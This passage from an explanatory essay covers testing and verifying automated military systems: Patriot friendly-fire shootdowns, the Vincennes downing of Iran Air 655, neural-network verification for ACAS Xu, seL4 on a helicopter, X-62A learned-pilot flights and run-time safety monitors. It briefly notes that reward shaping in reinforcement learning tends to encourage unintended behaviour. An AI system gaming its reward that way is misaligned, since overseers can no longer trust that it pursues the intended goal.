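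One of the criteria was that the aircraft did not reply to the identification query. Patriot's programmers, like those of the invented battery, had to decide how to treat an aircraft that sends no signal. They counted silence as a sign of an enemy missile, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment is also silent. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Allied aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded, and a power failure might have silenced that reply as well. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

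The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

The crew had a minute to think, but the Ministry of Defence reported that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they practised on generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that attributed the problems to 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, during which operators had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

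### Iraq: the automatic mode

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces much of the trouble to Patriot's automatic mode, which has a human only on the loop, whereas the semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop. Hawley was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s.

Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, unlike in the crowded airspace below that Patriot covers, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode did not suit ordinary air defence, and when Patriot entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use it. The Gulf War changed the Army's mind, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast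 for people to handle each step of an engagement.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before anything fired. They kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not shoot until somebody made a launcher ready. Some days later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the crews to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode would fire once a launcher was ready, and the first one available fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 in the area, killing the pilot.

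The commanders had tried to put a human in the loop without changing the software. As a result, the same order meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in the other, and the tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since in his view the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

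The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one in 20,000. The share of wrong shots was so high because Patriot engaged only nine real missiles. To keep that share below 1 per cent with the same traffic, Patriot could have shot down no more than about one sortie in 450,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would need some 1.35 million friendly flights without a mistake to show it met that standard.

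Testers could have found the particular faults of 2003 with far fewer flights. They could have played recordings of ordinary coalition traffic through the software, with some aircraft's identification equipment switched off, and counted how many aircraft the software labelled as missiles. A rehearsal with the launchers on standby and a false track on the screen would probably have shown what an order to ready the launchers would do. Firing at real missiles, the obvious way to test a missile defence, would have revealed neither problem, because it involves no friendly aircraft or false alarms.

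Finding a fault in testing does not ensure that it is fixed. Hawley reports that similar incidents happened in operational tests between the two wars and again in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. He blames the way the Department of Defense buys weapons. Most serious evaluation takes place just before a deadline, when the design is nearly finished and the programme has little time or money left to change it.

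### Supervising a machine that is usually right

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley replied that people are bad at watching a system that almost never goes wrong, and the longer it works well, the less they check it. When something unusual does happen, they have to work out what is going on before they can intervene, and they are slow because they have had little practice. He thinks it is largely unreasonable to expect reliable supervision under these conditions. Psychologists have also measured this automation bias in controlled studies, and the Army made it worse by explicitly telling crews to trust the machine.

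American law had long required "positive human control" of some missile defences. In Hawley's experience this had little effect, because officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. He argues that Patriot with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

Hawley concludes that more automation calls for more training. An operator who has to overrule the machine needs to know how it reaches its answers and where it tends to go wrong, which takes practice on hard cases. After 1991, the Army instead shortened training and used less experienced crews. It taught them drills to repeat, so they could handle unfamiliar situations no better than the software could. After 2003, it accepted that the system could be wrong and taught operators to question its labels, but Hawley says it did not lengthen their training much.

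Hawley still wants highly automated air defence, because operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed by many ballistic missiles at once. The coalition in Iraq took a similar risk when it restored human control after the F/A-18's loss, allowing Patriot units to fire only with specific approval from the Air Force. Such approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, but luckily Patriot units had no more missiles to stop.

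The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, while accepting that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. The sensible compromise is probably to let crews switch modes according to the threat and how many friendly aircraft are nearby. But the software must then make the current mode and the effect of each order impossible to overlook.

### USS Vincennes: correct data and a wrong report

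Patriot's crews believed their software when it was wrong, whereas the crew of USS Vincennes reported the opposite of what their software correctly displayed. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and fighter jets. Seven minutes later two missiles from Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

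The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's tapes. The two differed sharply for the moments around the launch:

| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | about 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
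| Identification code | 1100, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | 6760, on a channel used by civil aircraft |

The mistake began when an operator's identification equipment briefly registered a military code, which may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He had aimed the equipment at the area around the airport and had to move it by hand to follow an aircraft. He announced an F-14, and the label spread through the crew. He had also checked the timetable, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late. When one officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

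Rogers had told his superiors that he meant to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles. When it did, he held off, partly because it was giving off no military radar signals. Then a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own readout showed it climbing. Investigators suggested that this was "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress rejects information that contradicts what he expects to see. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on his screen, but he passed on the report without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt his men. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and trusted the officer.

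The ship's displays made the error easier to make. None of the four large screens for Vincennes's senior officers could show altitude as it changed, and the smaller readouts gave it as one number among many. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The airliner's track number had also changed from 4474 to 4131 during its approach. One operator called up the old number for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported a similar speed for the airliner, though this may be a coincidence.

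The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The senior officers who reviewed their report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. The investigators found, however, that American ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. They also cleared the crew of negligence and assigned part of the blame to Iran. Those judgements may deserve caution, since the American military was investigating itself. The finding about altitude is more convincing, because it contradicts the Navy's own sailors.

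A machine would not necessarily have made the right decision on Vincennes. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly but could not identify its type. An automatic rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and answered no warnings would also have destroyed the airliner, much as Patriot's rules led to the loss of the Tornado. With people making the decision, someone at least had the chance to suggest that the aircraft was an airliner.

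Tests of Aegis alone would not have exposed this problem, since the investigators found the system had worked as designed. The Navy would have had to test the crew and the system together, in an exercise with a gunboat attack and a late airliner, and compare the crew's reports with the tapes. Vincennes had practised against gunboats and missiles, but it left for the Gulf early and missed two exercises meant to prepare ships for the region. Crist suggested adding measures of human performance under stress to battle simulations. The Navy would need to run such trials with many crews, because people differ. The frigate USS Sides, which was not fighting the gunboats, tracked the same aircraft from 18 miles away. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft to be no threat and turned his attention elsewhere.

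## Proving properties of a neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

Better tests might have caught the faults in Patriot and Aegis, but each would have covered only the situations testers staged. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those nobody would think to try. For decades engineers could produce such proofs only for programs written by hand, and mostly short ones. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University produced them for neural networks that advise a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

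The networks belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. NASA had flown a different form of the system in 2014. Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five outputs: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It bases the choice on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter seen from above: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the two are at nearly the same height, and the seventh is the previous advice.

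The designers divided these quantities into a fine grid of situations and scored each of the five outputs in every situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and that a much coarser one, with 120 million situations, still needed more than two gigabytes. Even the coarser table is too large for the computers that regulators have already certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

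They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as using the table, and ACAS Xu may have to deal with 30 intruders within a second. They solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous outputs and nine values of the time to equal height. Only one network has to run at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

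A network only approximates the table. The first large network gave different advice in about 2 per cent of the situations in the coarser table. The first set of small networks increased near mid-air collisions in simulation by a quarter, from 1.47 to 1.85 per 10,000 encounters. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to a penalty that made the table's scores jump abruptly, which networks reproduce badly. After they changed the training, the rate fell to 1.45, though the networks still reversed the direction of a turn more often than the table did. These figures came from ten million simulated encounters, but the simulations could not rule out a bad output somewhere between the cases tried.

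### A proof about a network with two units

The ACAS Xu networks consist of simple units that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a learned number, and output the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. In symbols, a unit computes max(0, x). It is "on" when x is positive and "off" otherwise. A toy network with two such units is enough to show how a proof works:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x from −1 to 2.

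The claim is that f never exceeds 1. Trying a million values of x would not prove this, because there are infinitely many others. But the formula becomes a straight line once it is settled which units are on, so three cases cover everything:

| Range of x | max(0, x) | max(0, x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x, so at most 1 |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

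This proves the claim for every x in the range.

Working out the range of each unit separately takes less computation. The first unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and the second something between 0 and 1, so the difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim. A difference of 2 would require x to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second, and the method does not account for both units receiving the same x.

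Splitting into cases avoids this problem but can take a great deal of computation. Two units have four on-off combinations, one of which is impossible here because x cannot be both below 0 and above 1. Each further unit can double the number. The networks that the Stanford researchers checked have 300 units each, which gives up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations.

### What Reluplex proved

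Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Their program, also called Reluplex, is designed to delay splitting as long as possible. It searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated range for which the property is false. It lets a unit's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere, and after splitting about a tenth of the units the program could often settle the rest. If it exhausts the cases without finding a counterexample, the property holds.

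The team checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45. The times are totals for the checks that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays within a limit | 45 | held for 41, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst output | 36 | held for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
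| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | held | 8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | held | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | held | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 |
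| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | held | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | held | 6 |

The two false properties led to opposite conclusions. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, people decided that the networks were acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. Reluplex could show that the property and the networks conflicted, but someone who understood flying had to decide which was wrong.

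A property can also be true but provide little safety. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and each aircraft is flying towards the other at 960 feet a second or more. They will meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways. The networks never output "clear" at such a moment, which is reassuring, but a useful warning would have to come much earlier.

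Katz and colleagues did not prove that the sensors measure the intruder's position correctly, or that a drone that follows the advice will avoid a collision, which would also require a model of how both aircraft move. In the version that Julian and colleagues describe, other software adjusts the scores and combines the scores for several possible positions of the intruder, so a proof about one network's scores does not establish what the whole system will advise. The proofs themselves could also be wrong, because Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. The team measured and limited the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected an answer.

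The proofs also did not settle how to build the system. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes ACAS Xu's logic as a set of large tables and proposes shrinking them into diagrams of yes-or-no tests.

### Faster checkers and larger networks

Verification programs have improved greatly since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The problems cover the same ten properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. The programs proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. The gain comes from both faster hardware and better methods.

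The toy network shows how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, saves work. Instead of a fixed range for each unit, it uses straight lines that depend on x. Over the range from −1 to 2, max(0, x) never rises above the line 2(x + 1)/3, and max(0, x − 1) never falls below the line 2(x − 1)/3. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and leaves 4/3, so f is at most 4/3. This is much closer to the true maximum of 1 than the bound of 2 from fixed ranges. One split on the first unit then finishes the proof. If x is negative, both units are off and f is 0. If x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second at least x − 1, so f is at most 1. The proof needs two cases instead of three, and such savings multiply in a network with hundreds of units.

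A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove properties of it. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million learned numbers, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning program proved all 18 properties set for this network, though some of them let only a single pixel vary. It solved 38 of 60 problems about much smaller image classifiers, which were problems the organisers had chosen to be hard. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, no program proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36.

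Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks sorts small photographs into ten categories and is right 57 per cent of the time. A verifier could guarantee a correct answer for only 35 per cent of the photographs if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 8 levels out of 255. Ordinary networks come with no such guarantee, but they exceed 95 per cent accuracy on the same photographs, so a commander might reasonably prefer one of them.

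The verifiers themselves contain errors. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Vibecheck's creators produced it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model, which wrote much of the program. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check. People would then need to trust only that program, which could be much simpler.

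### Hand-written code: seL4 and the Little Bird helicopter

Proofs about hand-written programs have a longer history, and the American military has tried them on a real aircraft. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to build vehicles that attackers could not take over through their software. One of its main components was seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which other programs may use a computer's memory and devices. An Australian team had completed the proof of seL4 in 2009, after around 20 person-years of work. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, while Parnas had known of such proofs only for programs of fewer than 500 lines.

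The team proved that the kernel's code, written in the language C, does only what its specification allows. It follows that the kernel cannot crash or let an attacker run code inside it through the usual programming errors. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 cannot alter data that it has no right to alter. These results rest on assumptions:

- the processor and memory behave as their manuals describe;
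- the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code are correct;
- the compiler translates the C code faithfully, although the team later checked the translated code for some processors;
- whoever sets up the system gives each program the right permissions.

One trial used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start of HACMS, a red team, hired to attack the helicopter as an enemy would, could take it over. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4 and confined less trusted programs, such as the camera software, to their own compartments. In 2015 the red team was given access to one of these compartments and had six weeks to break out, but it failed to reach the helicopter's critical functions.

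One team's failure over six weeks would be weak evidence on its own, because a cleverer team might succeed. It is more convincing together with the proof, which covers every attack on the kernel that its assumptions allow. The trial tested some of those assumptions, such as whether the engineers had set the permissions correctly. But nobody proved that the helicopter would fly well or that the camera would identify anything correctly. If an authorised operator sent the helicopter to the wrong place, seL4 would still deliver the order.

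### Why nobody can specify "never target a civilian"

The properties of seL4 concern memory and permissions, and those of ACAS Xu concern distances, angles and speeds. Engineers can write all of these as formulas. An image classifier receives only the brightness of thousands of pixels, and no known formula over pixels picks out the images that show a civilian. If engineers had one, they could use it instead of training a network.

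Researchers usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one photograph that the network classifies correctly and prove that the answer stays the same for every image made by changing each pixel by at most a small amount, such as one level of brightness out of 255. For a photograph of a farmer, such a proof would rule out errors caused by slight noise. It would not apply if the farmer turned around or picked up a shovel, or even if the whole picture moved sideways by one pixel, since that changes some pixels at the edge of a dark coat by far more than one level. Even proofs for a thousand photographs would leave out almost everything a drone might see.

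Some researchers describe changes in the physical world instead. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers camera movements in a room, but only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the task is to check whether the first network estimates that distance closely enough. This covers more meaningful variety and is probably the most promising approach. However, the proof applies only to scenes that the second network can generate. If that network never learned to draw a child carrying a stick, the proof doesn't cover such a child. The programmers are relying on the second network to represent what civilians look like, so they would have to validate it too.

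Text presents the same difficulty. The competition includes two small networks that classify sentences, one of which is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate variations of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the resulting numbers, and ask whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a natural rewording may fall outside it. The proof also takes the larger model's numbers as given.

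Even a perfect description of appearances would not be enough for targeting, because whether a person is a lawful target depends on what he is doing and which group he belongs to. A man with a rifle beside a road may be a fighter or a shepherd guarding his animals. If the two look identical in an image, no rule that receives only the image can be right about both. An officer may know that shepherds use the road every morning, and a better network would need that information too.

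Engineers can prove simpler properties of a weapon that bear on civilian safety, such as that it never releases a bomb outside certain coordinates, never fires after a set time, and never fires without a valid authorisation. If the network is too complex to verify, they can put these rules in a run-time monitor, a simple program that can block the network's output. This is a good use of formal verification, because a machine can enforce such limits more reliably than a tired operator. But the officer who draws the boundary still has to find out whether civilians are inside it, and redraw it if they move.

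## Flight-testing a learned pilot: the X-62A experiments

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned program is safe can still test it if a person or another system can take over when it goes wrong. Since December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force have used this approach to test software that flies a fighter jet. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which copied a table of scores their designers had already worked out, the fighter programs learned largely by trial and error in a simulator, so engineers have no such table to check them against.

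The method is called reinforcement learning. A program tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used it to train opponents for a DARPA contest in simulated dogfights. Each new version fought stored copies of earlier ones, facing the skilled ones more often, and joined the store once it won often enough. Designers can speed up the learning by also rewarding useful intermediate steps, but DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage unintended behaviour.

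Eight teams entered the contest. In August 2020 the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset by five fights to none, mostly with quick and very accurate gun attacks from the front. The program had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. The Washington Times (2024) adds that its developers had not yet trained it to obey the rules that keep pilots safe. Attacking from the front risks a collision, which could kill a real pilot but in a simulator only loses the fight.

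### Twenty-one flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) then put software of this kind into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can mimic how other aircraft handle. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft saved the programme a year or more. In December 2022, three companies and the Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own software on the X-62A, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. A safety pilot on board could disconnect the software at any time.

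By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a real, piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, and finally to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. A safety pilot who noticed a mistake at that point could have done little to correct it, so the gradual build-up probably protected the crews at least as much as the switch did.

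Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the whole programme had only 21 flights. Even 21 faultless flights with unchanged software would be compatible with a 13 per cent chance of failure per flight, and this software kept changing. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The changes total more than 11 times the length of the seL4 kernel.

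Officials did not disclose who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that in DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed fighters "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the remark, but it is unclear from the quotation which test he meant or how DARPA had structured it.

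The score would in any case be a poor measure of safety, since a program can win ten fights and crash in the eleventh. A count of how often each version broke a training rule or came close to a limit would be more useful. The Department of Defense said the team had found new ways to test whether the programs avoided collisions, followed combat training rules and kept a clear line of fire, "in advance of formal verification methods". The evidence therefore came from trials in which a person was ready to intervene.

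### How a run-time monitor works

For a few physical dangers, a run-time monitor can do the safety pilot's job and react much faster. In its simplest form it repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The learned program proposes a manoeuvre.
2. The monitor uses a simple model of the aircraft to predict where this will take it in the next moment.
3. It checks whether a prepared escape, such as levelling the wings and pulling up, would still keep the aircraft within its limits on altitude, load (the g-force) and separation from other aircraft.
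4. If so, it lets the proposal through. If not, it starts the escape at once, while the escape still works.

Suppose the aircraft must stay above 10,000 feet. It is at 11,200 feet, descending at 300 feet a second, and the learned program proposes a steeper dive. After one second of that dive, it would be at 10,875 feet and descending at 350 feet a second. The escape slows the descent by 64 feet a second every second, so levelling off would take another 350² / (2 × 64), or about 960 feet, and the aircraft would bottom out at roughly 9,920 feet, below the limit. The monitor therefore rejects the dive and pulls up immediately. Pulling up now takes about 700 feet, so the aircraft levels off near 10,500 feet.

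The monitor can do this without any information about why the program proposed to dive. Engineers can therefore retrain the program as often as they like without rechecking the altitude limit, as long as they don't change the monitor or the aircraft. This reduces the conflict between frequent updates and a useful test record.

Human pilots benefit from monitors too. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts when a fighter is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls it up. Such crashes are the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Because pilots can lose consciousness under high g-forces, requiring them to approve the recovery would defeat the system's purpose.

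Singletary and colleagues built a smoother monitor, called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with the escape:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have to any limit if it began the escape now, and β is a number the designers choose. If β is 1, the escape contributes 5 per cent of the command when h is 3, 90 per cent when h is 0.1, and all of it when h is zero. A lower β would make the monitor intervene earlier but leave the pilot less freedom, so the programmers have to decide how to balance the two.

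The team ran 14 tests of Guardrails on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept it between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and stopped it from crossing an invisible boundary in others. The aircraft exceeded its load limits by fractions of a g, because the controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The mathematical guarantee applies to that model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the team suggests adding limits on its pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

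Singletary and colleagues left separation from other aircraft for later work. It is a harder problem than altitude because another pilot, unlike the ground, may turn at any moment. A monitor designed for the worst the other pilot could do would forbid most of a dogfight, but one designed for a pilot who flies straight on could allow a collision.

### Why the monitor cannot judge a target

All these limits concern quantities that an aircraft can measure or estimate. Height, speed and heading alone may not distinguish a bomber from an airliner, just as an image alone may not distinguish a combatant from an armed shepherd. If a fighter jet with such a monitor had met Iran Air Flight 655, the monitor could have prevented a collision and confirmed a clear line of fire, but these limits would not have made it block the shot.

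Training in the contest simulator would not have taught the programs when to leave an aircraft alone, because the only other aircraft in a fight was always an enemy and they were rewarded for shooting it down. If the monitor also blocks any launch that a person has not approved, that person makes the judgement.

### From the simulator to the sky

DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights but "some differences" from the simulations, which is a mild case of distribution shift. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots noticed that the software closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says that precision and safety improved at once. Without the flights and the pilots' advice,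 the engineers might not have known that they needed the rule or what it should be.

The flights were still much simpler than war. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, jamming and similar interference, or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since begun testing with real sensors. In a test called HAVE HEAT, according to the Air Force Test Center, software on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft.

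In another project, Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to test software for evading missiles. Its engineers fed what they learned from each flight back into the simulator, and The Aviationist (2026) reports that they developed and tested updates within hours. This process corrects errors that flights reveal, but it does little about missiles that behave in ways nobody has observed. A few hours is also too short for a long series of trials of each new version.

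Colonel Dan Javorsek, who directed American operational testing of the F-35 fighter, thought the Air Force was flying far too little. His *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022) cited an estimate that a driverless car needs 275 million miles of testing to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. (By the 3/n rule, that many miles without a fatal crash would put the fatal crash rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.) Car companies had thousands of vehicles and twenty years of gradual improvement, while the Air Force had one or two suitable aircraft. He wanted it to use whole squadrons for testing and count the hours between the times a pilot had to take over.

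DARPA (2026) announced in July that learned software was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and machine control. Several F-16s now have the kit. DARPA plans to use them for combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, and acknowledges that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust such software in war.

### Measuring trust

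ACE also aimed to measure how far pilots trusted the software. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted two-seat L-29 jets with sensors that record the pilot's physical responses. The pilot managed a wider battle while the software was supposed to handle the dogfight. A pilot who kept looking up to check on the software presumably did not trust it much.

Low trust is a problem only if the software deserves more. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, defines calibrated trust using three probabilities: the pilot's chance of succeeding alone, the software's chance of succeeding, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. Suppose the pilot would win 70 per cent of fights and the software 60 per cent, but he thinks it would win 80. He trusts it too much and will hand over fights that he should keep. If the software would win 80 per cent and he thinks it would win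 60, he trusts it too little. These errors resemble automation bias and algorithm aversion respectively.

Sensors and questionnaires can give some indication of how good a pilot thinks the software is, but somebody still has to find out how good it is in the situation at hand. Taylor's team built a cockpit display that showed the software's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and found the number hard to compute and useful only if reliable. To correct a pilot's trust, the display must sometimes show that the pilot should rely on the software less.

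Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guides pilots' attention during live manoeuvres. With it, pilots performed their other tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. But the software only appeared to be in control, so the experiment could not show whether the extra trust was justified. Better performance is the more useful finding, since pilots can also come to trust a bad program more after seeing it perform well by chance.

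### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Kendall said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Ground tests of two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began in May 2025, according to Airforce Technology's *Collins and GA-ASI advance CCA with Sidekick flight demonstration*. Dan Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* dates the YFQ-42A's first flights to that August. In a later test, it flew for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it mission-level commands.

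*New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that one of the drones had fired a real AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the drones would join crewed aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise. In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

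These are mostly demonstrations and developmental tests, which show what the aircraft and software can do but not how often they fail. A large exercise comes closer to operational testing. The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June, before either of the autumn events. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* gives the Air Force's target as 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. Buying early is easier to defend for the airframe than for the software. The Air Force can keep changing the software, but each change weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

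The October flight did not settle how pilot and software would divide the most important judgement, the decision to fire. The F-22 pilot gave broad instructions, and the software worked out how to follow them in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In a real fight, an order to attack a group of aircraft could count as approval for every missile that follows, or the pilot could have to approve each launch. The Air Force calls the drones "semi-autonomous", which fits both arrangements. The live missile shot does not settle this either, because in a test people choose the target beforehand.

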